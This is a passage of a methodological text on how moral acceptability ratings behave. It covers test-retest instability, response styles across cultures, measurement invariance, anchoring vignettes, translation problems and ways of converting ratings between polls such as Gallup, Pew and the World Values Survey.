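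The same difference between two groups' averages could come from many people moving a little or from a few reversing their judgment, so it does not show how many individuals would have answered differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this argument about framing effects in general, meaning changes caused by how or in what order a researcher presents a case. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Researchers running such a test also need to know how often people change their answers when the presentation stays the same.

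### The same person a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how moral judgments change over time. They gave 288 participants, mostly British, six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" at 4. They answered again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that they would be less likely to recognise the stories.

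| What the agent could do | Changed the number | Crossed the midpoint | Correlation between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make noise so that a shark attacks one swimmer instead of five | 55% | 16% | .62 |
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% | .55 |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 48% | 10% | .72 |
| Kill a patient to give his organs to five others | 30% | 8% | .61 |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 55% | 16% | .66 |
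| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 51% | 12% | .74 |
| Average | 49% | 14% | .66 |

About half the answers changed, and those that did moved by an average of 1.93 points. One answer in seven crossed the midpoint, and about one in nine moved onto or off it. Only 5% of participants repeated all six ratings, and 54% reversed at least one verdict, so the instability was not limited to a few careless people.

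The organ transplant case shows why a correlation is a poor summary of stability. It had the fewest changed answers but one of the lowest correlations, probably because most people condemned the killing. A correlation measures how well differences between people's ratings persist when they answer again, so it falls when their ratings differ little, even if nearly everyone repeats their answer.

These results give a rough estimate of the noise in one person's rating. The average squared change, counting unchanged answers as zero, was about .49 × (1.93² + 1.28²) = 2.6, where 1.28 is the standard deviation of the size of the changes. Each change contains the noise of two ratings, so the noise in a single rating has a variance of 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. On a range from 0 to 1, that is .19, more than four times the rounding error of a seven-point scale. A single rating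 could easily be two points away from that person's long-run average. Averaging over 100 respondents reduces the standard deviation of this noise to only about 0.1 points.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether some of the changes were real changes of mind. They expected people who had found better reasons to keep their new view, so they invited the participants back for a third week. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two weeks were instead much more likely to cross it again (odds ratio 4.94). People with higher scores for open-minded thinking also did not change their answers more often.

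*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same data, reports that a change in the first week predicted a change in the opposite direction in the second, with a slope of −0.39. The slope would be zero if every change were lasting and unrelated to the one before, and −0.5 if every change were random noise around a fixed opinion, because an unusually high second answer makes the first change positive and the next one negative. The observed slope is much closer to the value expected from noise.

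Answers collected years apart also suggest that most instability does not come from gradual changes in outlook. Rehren reanalysed the answers of 127 people to general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money. Depending on the moral theme, 44–51% of answers changed over about two and a half years and 13–20% changed sides. Over the following year, the figures were 34–45% and 10–15%. If gradual changes in outlook caused most of the instability, answers should change much more over years than over a week. The comparison is loose because the statements differed in content and format from the dilemmas rated a week apart.

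Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their average correlation of .66 as a replication of an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, which found the same value. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes/no dilemmas, while the later figure is the typical correlation for ratings of one dilemma. An average of five answers should be more stable than one answer, so the match suggests that the single yes/no answers were less reliable than the single ratings.

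Repeating a question many times shows more about how stable a person's answers are than a single retest can. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants saw six pairs of patients twice per session. They made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12–14% of the time for the three controversial pairs.

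A person's answers on two occasions would differ more often than these departures suggest. For the least stable pair, the average and spread of the departures imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were less consistent on choices they found difficult or took longer over. This fits the cut-point model, since difficult choices probably lie close to the border between the two answers.

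Philosophers disagree about whether instability of this size matters. Rehren quotes one who "might be happy to accept" that a fifth of their moral judgments are off track, and replies that we would not tolerate such an error rate in science, where less is often at stake. For measurement, the importance of the instability depends on how the rating is used. A person's rating of one dilemma on one day is weak evidence that they are a "utilitarian", but the instability affects the mean of a large sample much less.

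Participants in both retest studies judged what someone *should* do, not whether an act is acceptable, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how stable acceptability ratings would be.

### Calibration items and practice trials

Researchers can reduce the influence of the list with calibration items, a set of acts that every respondent sees before or among the acts of interest. The simplest set includes only the extremes, but in the worked example both lists already ran from 0 to 1, and the ratings still differed by 1.5 points because the ranks differed.

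Calibration items spread over the whole range work better, at least in theory. If the researcher adds the same ten acts to both lists, with severities of .05, .15 and so on up to .95, eight of the other 14 acts are milder than the target in the first list and six in the second. The target's predicted ratings become 4.21 and 3.79, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to about 0.4. Respondents can also read the full list before rating anything, as Birnbaum had students do in one experiment, so that they see the range before giving their first rating.

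The calibration items become part of the context, so the choice of items affects the target's rating. Adding one atrocity of severity 2 to the first list would lower the target's predicted rating from 4.75 to 3.55. Calibration items make two studies more comparable only if both studies use the same ones. The same is true of example ratings in a language model's prompt.

Practice may make ratings slightly more stable. Among the 241 people who completed all three weeks in Rehren's data, the average correlation rose from .67 between the first two weeks to .74 between the last two, and the share of changed answers fell from 48% to 43%. People may have become used to the scale, or they may have remembered their previous answers. It is uncertain whether a few practice trials at the start of a session would have the same effect. The results for philosophers suggest that familiarity does not remove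 order effects.

Randomising the order of the acts deals with order effects more dependably than practice ratings do. Earlier acts still influence later ones, but no act always benefits or suffers from its position. Each respondent also rates one act first, before the others can affect the answer, so researchers can compare these first ratings with the rest to see how much the other acts matter.

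None of these measures removes the noise in a person's answers. Asking each person again and averaging the answers gives a more reliable description of individuals. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, a reliability of .66 for one occasion becomes .80 for two and .85 for three. For estimating how a population sees an act, new respondents add more precision than repeat ratings. At a reliability of .66, asking everyone twice improves the precision of the mean only as much as recruiting 20% more people.

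## How people and cultures differ in their use of the scale

Averaging over many respondents removes most of the random noise in their answers, but not habits they share. If people in one country avoid the ends of the scale and people in another favour them, the two countries' mean ratings can differ without any moral disagreement.

### Habits that change the mean

A response style is a respondent's habit of using the scale in a certain way regardless of the item's content. People with an extreme style favour the end points, and people with a midpoint style favour the centre. People with an acquiescent style favour "agree" or whichever answer sounds positive.

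The cut-point model shows how each habit affects the mean rating. Suppose people in four countries judge three acts the same way. Most people condemn the first act (μ = −1), opinion is divided on the second (μ = 0), and most people accept the third (μ = 1). In a country with no marked habit, the cut-points of a seven-point acceptability scale lie at −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. In the other three countries, an extreme style shrinks these cut-points to 60% of their values, a midpoint style stretches them to 150%, and an agreeing style lowers each of them by 0.4.

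| Habit in the country | Mean for the condemned act | Mean for the disputed act | Mean for the accepted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 4.00 | 5.47 |
| Extreme | 2.20 | 4.00 | 5.80 |
| Midpoint | 2.91 | 4.00 | 5.09 |
| Agreeing | 3.08 | 4.62 | 5.96 |

The extreme country looks about 0.7 points harsher than the midpoint country on the condemned act and more lenient by the same amount on the accepted one. A researcher who asked about only one act would report that people in the extreme country are stricter or more lenient, depending on the act.

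The effect of an agreeing style depends on the wording. If the people in the last row rated their agreement that the disputed act was *wrong*, the same habit would give a mean of 4.62 for wrongness, which becomes 3.38 after reversal. The country's scores on the two questions would differ by 1.24 points even though its views had not changed.

### Evidence from many countries

Countries seem to differ in how people use rating scales. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a comparison of 26 countries. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less often and disagreed more often than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in China and Hong Kong used the middle of the scale often and the ends rarely, while those in India and Malaysia did the reverse. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and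 the most middle answers of any country in the comparison.

Such comparisons must separate a habit of choosing extreme answers from strong opinions about the questions asked. Someone who rates torture, murder and rape at 1 has given three extreme answers but does not necessarily have a habit of answering that way. Researchers therefore count extreme answers across many unrelated questions. *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* tested five ways of doing this on 6,146 people from 36 countries. Counting how often a person chose either end point worked slightly better than more elaborate indexes of spread.

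He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, looked for habits in using response scales in answers to factual questions from 152,514 people in 22 countries, who had taken part in an international assessment of adult skills. The habits still appeared, and they were related, since a preference for the ends of the scale went with less use of the midpoint and less agreement. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in the facts people reported, but moral or political conviction is unlikely to explain it.

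Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, varied the format of the questions and found that the differences in response style between nationalities changed with it. A correction for a country's response style worked out on a five-point agreement scale may therefore be wrong for a later study that uses a nine-point acceptability scale.

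Changing the response format can reduce these response habits. According to Harzing, moving from five to seven points reduced extreme and midpoint answering but did little about habitual agreement and disagreement. Asking people to rank the options removed all four habits, because a ranking forces everyone to spread their answers in the same way. However, a ranking doesn't show how acceptable people find each act, so someone who thinks all five acts are monstrous can give the same ranking as someone who thinks they are all harmless.

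### Rating against the people nearby

Respondents can also differ in the standard they apply. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, describe a reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against the standards of those around them, so differences between groups shrink or even reverse in the ratings. They illustrate this with height. In a country where men average 5'8", a man of 5'9" feels a little tall, while in a country where men average 6'0", a man of 5'11" feels a little short. If both rate their height from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man gives the higher rating.

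Heine and colleagues tested the idea on collectivism, the tendency to put one's group before oneself. Most scholars of East Asia describe its people as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaire results do not consistently show this difference. Of the 76 published comparisons they found, 42 pointed in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, no better than chance. But when they showed one of these questionnaires to 14 academic specialists on Japan, the majority opinion on each of its 23 items was that Japanese and North Americans differ in the expected way.

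In the main experiment, 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada filled in the questionnaire three times. The expected pattern was weak when no comparison group was named (eta-squared = .03). It was strong when respondents compared themselves with people from the other country (.31), and it reversed when they compared themselves with people from their own country.

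Those answers could reflect stereotypes about the other nation, so a further analysis avoided naming any nation. Among students in Canada, those of European descent scored as more independent and less group-minded than those of Asian descent. The expected overall pattern did not appear between Canadians and Japanese, who are further apart culturally but compare themselves with different people.

The effect is not universal. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* used two large international surveys to compare people's ratings of their own social and economic position with national wealth. If respondents compared themselves only with their compatriots, the two should be unrelated, but people in richer countries placed themselves higher. The preprint concludes that researchers can take Likert ratings more or less at face value. That goes too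 far, because the correlation could be strong even if comparison with compatriots made the differences between countries smaller. People may also know more about how their country compares with others in wealth than in manners or morals. Heine and colleagues themselves expected the effect not to apply to some questions, including those about life satisfaction and concrete behaviour.

Most of this evidence concerns people rating themselves, whereas people answering an acceptability item rate an act. Local standards could still affect these ratings, but they might widen the gap between countries rather than narrow it as in the height example. Suppose officials in one country routinely demand a month's wages, and officials in another almost never take anything. A small gift to a clerk may look trivial compared with local practice in the first country and scandalous in the second. It is hard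 to say whether this difference comes from scale use at all, since people in the first country may really find the gift less wrong.

### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Statisticians ask whether an instrument works alike in two groups by testing measurement invariance, the condition that the same underlying judgment yields the same expected rating in every group. The test needs several items that measure one thing. It usually describes each item with a straight line:

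expected rating = ν + λη

Here η is the person's position on the underlying attitude, such as permissiveness about sex and family. The loading λ is how many points the rating rises when η rises by one unit, and the intercept ν is the expected rating when η is zero. Unlike the cut-point model, this version treats the ratings as interval data.

Each of three conditions permits more than the one before:

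- **Same structure** (configural invariance): the same items belong together in every group. Researchers can then compare the pattern of correlations, meaning which items go with which, but not the size of any score.
- **Same loadings** (metric invariance): a one-unit difference in attitude produces the same difference in ratings everywhere. Researchers can then compare differences between people within each group, as well as how strongly the attitude relates to something else, such as age.
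- **Same intercepts** (scalar invariance): people with the same attitude give the same expected rating everywhere. Only then can researchers compare group means.

Suppose the expected answer to an item on divorce is 2 + 1.5η in one country and 3 + 1.5η in another, where η is the person's attitude. Within either country, two people whose attitudes are one unit apart differ by 1.5 points, so differences can be compared between the countries. But two people with the same attitude, η = 2, would be expected to answer 5 in the first country and 6 in the second. If the loading in the second country were 0.75 instead of 1.5, the same gap in attitude would look half as large there, and differences could not be compared either.

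To run the test, researchers fit the model separately in each group, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. A common measure of fit is the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit. A drop of more than .01 usually counts as failure. *Doping Use in High-School Students* reports a typical outcome for a questionnaire on attitudes to doping and the excuses people make for it. All three conditions held between boys and girls. Across Italy, Romania and Turkey, forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI by only .005, but forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it too much, because of six items.

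Passing all three tests does not prove that the means are comparable. If people in one country add half a point to every item out of habit, and the items have equal loadings, the ratings look exactly as they would if those people were more permissive. The tests miss this habit because they detect only items that behave differently from each other across countries. They also don't help with a single rating item, which most dilemma studies use. The same limits apply when one of the groups is a language model.

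### How moral questionnaires fare

The World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since the 1980s, asks whether acts such as divorce, abortion and prostitution can be justified. Respondents answer from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". Researchers compared national means long before they checked whether the means were comparable. *Can we compare attitudes towards crime around the world?* was the first to test the Morally Debatable Behavior Scale, a well-known scale made from these items, against all three conditions. It used data from 59,482 people in 44 countries, collected in the survey's seventh wave.

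A smaller set of the items passes the first step. *Alignment method for measurement invariance* (Rudnev, 2019) treats the questions on homosexuality, prostitution, abortion and divorce in ten countries as measures of one attitude to sexual and reproductive morality. The common structure fitted well (CFI = .995), provided that the model allowed answers on abortion and divorce to be related for reasons beyond that attitude. The good fit shows that the four questions are related to one another in each country, but it does not justify ranking the countries.

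Results are worse for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used measure of how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Iurino and Saucier tested its short form in 27 countries on five continents and had difficulty fitting the five-part structure at all, a failure at the first step of testing comparability. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for at least five moralities in data from 30 societies, but the loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the rest. The two papers disagree about whether the theory is universal, but neither result allows a comparison of national means. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* therefore advises against comparing means on this questionnaire until a version with stable intercepts exists.

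People can also differ in how they use a scale for reasons other than nationality. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students, and the five-part structure did not hold within that one sample. *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners* found that items worked differently for prisoners and other people. A statistical method called alignment dealt with the problem. Alignment does not require items to work identically in every group. It looks for the solution in which most items differ little between groups and only a few differ a lot.

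Tests that allow small differences between groups can lead to a different conclusion about comparability than tests that require exact equality. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (2020) examined a five-item measure of the belief that good and evil are real forces in the world. Exact tests gave only marginal support for equal loadings, and only on some items. A test that tolerated small differences supported equal intercepts for some of the items, and the researchers concluded that the means were comparable. Whether they are depends on whether the differences in intercepts are small enough not to distort the differences between countries that a researcher wants to report.

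Very large differences between societies are probably real even when measurement is imperfect. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, scores on a scale of individualistic morality ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Across 71 societies, these scores correlated at .90 with a measure of freedom-of-choice values and at .81 with the difference between ratings of two groups of moral foundations. The second correlation is more reassuring, even though it relies on moral foundations items, because subtracting one rating from another removes much of the effect of a general tendency to agree. Correlations this high suggest that the broad ranking is right, but they do not show that adjacent societies are in the right order.

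### What a trolley study in 45 countries can compare

Dilemma studies usually have one rating per act, so researchers cannot test them for invariance, but they can still draw some conclusions safely. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into three clusters. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was on a scale from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 9 ("completely acceptable"). In one version the agent pushes a man off a footbridge with a pole, and in another a switch drops him onto the track. The researchers tested whether personal force makes the killing less acceptable everywhere.

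| Cluster | Fall in mean rating when the agent uses personal force | The same fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Differences in scale use do not change the direction of this effect. Each participant read one version, chosen at random, so the people who rated the push and those who rated the switch used the scale in the same way on average. In the cut-point model, raising μ makes a rating at or below any given point less likely, wherever a population's cut-points lie. The act with the higher average judgment therefore gets the higher mean rating, as long as judgments of the two acts are equally spread.

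The size of the effect is less certain. The fall was nearly twice as large in the Southern cluster as in the Western one, which could happen if people in the Southern cluster used the ends of the scale more. Dividing each fall by the standard deviation partly checks for this, because an extreme response style also increases the spread of ratings. The ratio between the two clusters hardly changes, so response style alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, when Bago and colleagues included people who already knew such dilemmas, the falls were 0.94 in the Southern cluster and 0.65 in the Western one, so much of the gap depended on who was in the sample.

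Comparing the clusters' overall levels of acceptability is riskier still. Bago and colleagues expected people in collectivist countries to find the sacrifice less acceptable, but found no evidence of such a link. In Harzing's data, however, collectivist countries also had more of an agreeing style, which would raise their ratings. This could have offset a real difference in judgment, so the absence of a link is as hard to interpret as a link would have been. The main analyses also left out participants who said they found the material confusing, who made up about 19% of the Eastern sample, 12% of the Southern and 9% of the Western.

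Other research also finds a shared order but different levels of acceptability. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three trolley dilemmas. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that, in this study, the dilemmas came in the same order in every country, but people in Eastern countries found sacrifice less acceptable than people in Western ones. The shared order is strong evidence about moral judgment. The lower acceptability in Eastern countries may be too, but it could also come from a stricter use of the word "acceptable".

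### Re-expressing answers with fixed cases

To compare levels, researchers need a way to locate each person's cut-points. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed having everyone also rate a few fixed cases, called anchoring vignettes (which are unrelated to the labels on the scale). If two people rate the same vignette differently, researchers using this method attribute the difference to scale use and correct the two people's other answers for it.

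King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The uncorrected answers implied that the Chinese had more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting the government to address their lack of clean drinking water. The least powerful, Moses, cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. Once the self-ratings were corrected for how respondents had rated the invented people, they implied that the Mexicans had more say.

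In the simplest version of the method, suppose Dana and Emil rate an executive's padded expense account on a seven-point acceptability scale. They then rate three fixed cases on the same scale: stealing from a charity box, keeping extra change given by mistake in a shop, and taking a pen home from work. The researcher then replaces each person's rating of the expense account with its position among that person's ratings of the fixed cases. The position is 1 if the person rated the expense account below the charity box, 2 if level with it, 3 if between the charity box and the change, and so on up to 7 if above the pen.

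| | Charity box | Extra change | Pen | Expense account | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Emil | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Dana gave the expense account a higher number than Emil did, but Emil was more lenient about it relative to keeping the change, which Emil rated lower than the expense account and Dana rated higher.

When someone gives two fixed cases the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, the researcher may only be able to place that person's position within a range. The simple version of the method also requires everyone to rate every fixed case. King and colleagues therefore developed a statistical version that estimates how the cut-points vary with characteristics such as age or country. In this version, only part of the sample has to rate the fixed cases.

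Both versions rest on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, which means that a person uses the scale the same way for the fixed cases as for the question of interest. This could fail in King and colleagues' survey if people applied a different standard to themselves than to Moses. It is less likely to fail with moral ratings, because the expense account case and the fixed cases all describe acts by other people.

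Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of the measured quality in each fixed case, apart from random error. This is plausible for political influence, because the description of Moses states facts about what he can do. For moral acceptability, the level is itself a moral judgment, and people may disagree about it. Perhaps Dana and Emil use the scale identically, and Dana is more relaxed about all kinds of dishonesty. Dana's 5 and Emil's 4 would then be accurate, and the correction would have reversed a true difference. Researchers cannot tell from these ratings alone whether Dana and Emil differ in how they use the scale or in their moral views.

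Choosing fixed cases on which everyone agrees is of limited help. Nearly everyone would rate torturing a child for fun 1 and drinking a glass of water 7, so these ratings reveal little about where people place the cut-points in between. The cases that would locate those cut-points are the ones people are most likely to disagree about. Even without vignette equivalence, the recoded answers keep a modest meaning, since they still show that Emil finds the expense account more acceptable than keeping the change and that Dana finds it less acceptable.

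### Translating "acceptable"

All these comparisons assume that people in different countries answered the same question. The laboratories working with Bago and colleagues translated the survey, had other translators translate it back, and discussed the discrepancies. Two non-academics then checked the result for misunderstandings, and each laboratory suggested adjustments for its own participants.

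Back-translation catches errors of meaning better than differences in strength or range. The Japanese verb *yurusu*, for example, can mean both "permit" and "forgive". A translator could use it to translate "Is this permissible?", and another could translate the question back into English without anyone noticing the ambiguity. But people forgive only what they think was wrong, so a respondent who reads *yurusu* as "forgive" is answering a different question. The scale's labels raise the same difficulty, because the translations of "slightly" and "completely" need to be as strong as the originals.

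People can also differ in what they consider immoral. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* notes that ordinary ideas of "immoral behavior" differ between East and West. If the word covers rudeness to a parent in one language and mainly harm or injustice in another, even a perfect dictionary translation will not make the ratings equivalent. In *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, health professionals in California, France and China judged patients who misuse drugs or alcohol, and the instrument passed only the first test of invariance. The researchers suggest that one cause was how people in each place understood the wording. However, some respondents in France and China answered on paper, while everyone in California answered online, so the translation may not be the cause.

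Giving everyone the survey in English avoids translation but introduces another bias. In Harzing's research, respondents chose more middle answers in English and more extreme ones in their own language. This could help explain why Chinese students rated the footbridge push less harshly in English. Their ratings in Chinese were close to the bottom of the scale, so a greater preference for the middle would have raised the mean in English even if their judgments had not changed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because more of them also called the push permissible in English when the only answers were yes and no.

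## Converting and pooling ratings from different studies

All the laboratories that worked with Bago and colleagues used the same nine-point scale. Most researchers choose their scales independently, so anyone who compares or pools their results has to convert the ratings first. The common methods put the ratings in the same units, but they cannot make equal ratings from different studies mean the same thing.

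### Rescaling to a range from 0 to 1

Linear rescaling subtracts the lowest number on the scale and divides by the range:

rescaled rating = (x − min) / (max − min)

The conversion formula sets the lowest answer to 0 and the highest to 1. It does not use the labels, so answers with different meanings can get the same value.

| Scale | Answer | What the answer means | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 1–7 | 4 | "Neither acceptable nor unacceptable" | .50 |
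| Geipel and colleagues, 1–7 | 4 | "Permissible" | .50 |
| Pellegrini and colleagues, 0–7 | 4 | No label, just above the centre | .57 |
| World Values Survey, 1–10 | 5 | No label, but many people seem to treat it as the middle | .44 |

The centre of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, which nobody can choose. When Americans rated homosexuality on this scale in 2017, 430 chose 5, 65 chose 4 and 118 chose 6, according to the World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2024). *Attitudes on the Justifiability of Abortion in the United States*, a teaching data set, likewise notes "curious heaping patterns" in earlier American answers on this scale. If people choose 5 to mean "in between", rescaling records these neutral people as leaning towards condemnation.

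On the scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", a researcher could treat every answer from 4 upwards as full acceptance, so that 1 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. This conversion requires the individual answers because the group mean can hide disagreement. If half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 7, the mean is 4, which converts to 1, but converting each answer before averaging gives .50.

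Rescaling also exaggerates the spread of ratings from short scales. With seven equal categories, judgments below .14 all become 0 and those above .86 all become 1. If judgments were spread evenly across the range, the standard deviation would be .33 on the seven-point scale and .29 on a slider, even though respondents disagreed equally in both cases.

The method works best when two scales have the same question and end labels and differ only in length. It also preserves the pattern within a study, because it shrinks all differences between acts by the same factor.

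### Counting the people who accept

Researchers can avoid averages by reporting the share of respondents who chose an accepting answer, but they then have to decide which answers count as accepting. The table applies three rules for this to the 2017 American answers about homosexuality and to World Values Survey counts for euthanasia from the same sample. The figures exclude people who gave no answer and are not weighted to match the population.

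| Summary | Homosexuality | Euthanasia |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering 8–10 | 49% | 30% |
| Share answering 6–10 | 57% | 47% |
| Share answering 5–10 | 74% | 65% |
| Mean | 6.50 | 5.38 |
| Rescaled mean | .61 | .49 |

Splitting the scale at 5.5 counts the 18% of these Americans who answered 5 as rejecting euthanasia, which produces a 53% majority against it. If those respondents meant to take no side, 47% leaned towards acceptance and only 35% towards rejection. The mean of 5.38 is also ambiguous, because it is below the arithmetic centre of 5.5 but above 5, the answer that many people use as the middle.

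King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) uses the strictest of the three rules, counting answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 1 to 3 as "not justifiable". The researchers chose these groups after examining the answers and comparing them with similar questions on fully labelled scales. By this rule, 44% of Americans thought homosexuality justifiable in 2017. The difference from the 49% in the table seems to be mainly due to weighting.

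Readers can easily overlook such a rule. Some British media reported that 47% of people considered abortion justifiable, which could suggest that the other 53% opposed it. In *World Values Survey*, a commentary for the abortion provider MSI, McCudden (2023) pointed out that only 7% had answered "never justifiable" and 27% "always justifiable". McCudden has a stake in the debate, but the correction follows from how the researchers grouped the answers.

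### One issue in three polls

Every May, Gallup asks Americans whether they personally believe various things are "morally acceptable or morally wrong". Pew offers a third answer, "not a moral issue". The table compares both polls with the World Values Survey on homosexuality, which Gallup now calls "gay or lesbian relations".

| Poll | Accepting answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2017 | 8–10 on a scale from "never" to "always justifiable" | 44% |
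| Gallup, May 2017 | "Morally acceptable" | 63% |
| Pew, May 2025 | "Morally acceptable" | 23% |
| Gallup, May 2025 | "Morally acceptable" | 64% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | "Morally acceptable" | 62% |

The World Values Survey figure is old, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* describes an eighth wave, planned for 2024–2026, that includes the United States. But changing opinions cannot explain the 19-point gap from Gallup's result, which appeared within a single year, or the 41-point gap between Gallup and Pew, which appeared within a single month.

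Most of the gap between Gallup's and Pew's results comes from the third answer, "not a moral issue." Gallup recorded it only when respondents volunteered it, and 1% did so in May 2025 (*Values and Beliefs*, 2026). Pew offered it as an option, and 37% chose it (Evans and Corichi, *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, 2026). The shares who condemned homosexuality were much closer, at 33% in Gallup's poll and 39% in Pew's.

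Evans and Corichi add "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue" together to count people with no moral objection. For homosexuality, the total is 60%, close to Gallup's figure, but the method does not work for every issue. The last column below shows what share of Pew's "not a moral issue" group would have to say "acceptable" to match Gallup's figure, if everyone else gave the same answer in both polls.

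| Issue | Gallup 2026: acceptable / wrong | Pew 2025: acceptable / not a moral issue / wrong | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 62% / 33% | 23% / 37% / 39% | 105% |
| Divorce | 74% / 19% | 31% / 45% / 23% | 96% |
| Abortion | 49% / 41% | 21% / 31% / 47% | 90% |
| Death penalty | 52% / 39% | 38% / 26% / 34% | 54% |
| Pornography | 31% / 64% | 15% / 32% / 52% | 50% |

Nearly everyone in the middle group would have to accept divorce, but only about half would have to accept the death penalty. The figure for homosexuality is 105%, which is impossible if everyone else answers consistently, though sampling error could account for the excess. Gallup's margin of error is five percentage points for each issue, too small to explain the whole range from 50% to 105%.

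The polls also differ in ways that affect the comparison. Gallup interviews people by telephone, while most of Pew's respondents answer online. Pew asks about "viewing pornography" and Gallup about "pornography", which could also cover making it. The difference in year probably matters less. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports significant falls since 2025 for five issues, none of them in the table.

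The third answer changes the order of the issues. In Pew's poll, 38% call the death penalty acceptable and 31% say the same of divorce, whereas in Gallup's, divorce is ahead by 22 points. Similar shares of Pew's respondents explicitly approve of each, but far more think that divorce is not a moral matter.

Comparisons between groups can also reverse depending on which answer is counted. Half of Americans under 30 told Pew that eating meat is morally acceptable, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to call it wrong (7% compared with 2%), while the older group more often said it was not a moral issue.

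Placing "not a moral issue" at the midpoint of a scale would be a mistake. In a Pew Research Center survey (2022), 44% of people who wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances said it was not a moral issue, as did 24% of those who wanted it legal with some exceptions. People who give this answer about abortion seem more likely to consider it permissible than to be undecided. The answer may mean something else for the death penalty, which people can regard as a question of law or public safety.

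### Standardized scores and effect sizes

Instead of fixing the end points, a researcher can measure each rating from its study's own average. A standardized score is

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the mean ratings of three acts are 2, 3 and 4 in one country and 4, 5 and 6 in another. Standardizing the means within each country gives −1, 0 and 1 in both. This removes a distortion if people in the second country merely choose higher numbers out of habit, but it removes a real difference if they are more lenient. Standardized scores can show whether two countries agree on which acts are worse, but not which country condemns them more.

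The scores also depend on the other acts in the study. An act rated 3 has a score of 0 among acts rated 2, 3 and 4, but a score of 1 among acts rated 1, 2 and 3, even though the act and people's opinions of it are the same.

Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, usually standardize the difference between two conditions instead:

d = (mean in condition 1 − mean in condition 2) / standard deviation

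The effect size d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The units cancel, so a study with a seven-point scale can be pooled with one that used a slider. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) used d to pool 50 experiments on whether unrelated feelings of disgust make people judge others more harshly. It found a small average effect of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. On a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.11 is about a fifth of a point.

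This approach suits their question because each experiment compares people who used the same scale, so the meta-analyst doesn't have to assume that a 5 means the same in every laboratory. But all the scales must run in the same direction. If an acceptability scale isn't reversed, harsher judgment will appear as a negative effect and cancel out results from other studies.

Still, d depends on how much ratings vary within a study. If disgust lowers acceptability by half a point in each of two samples, d is 0.25 where the standard deviation is 2 and 0.40 where it is 1.25. A sample of like-minded students can therefore produce a larger d than a national sample, even if disgust affects everyone equally.

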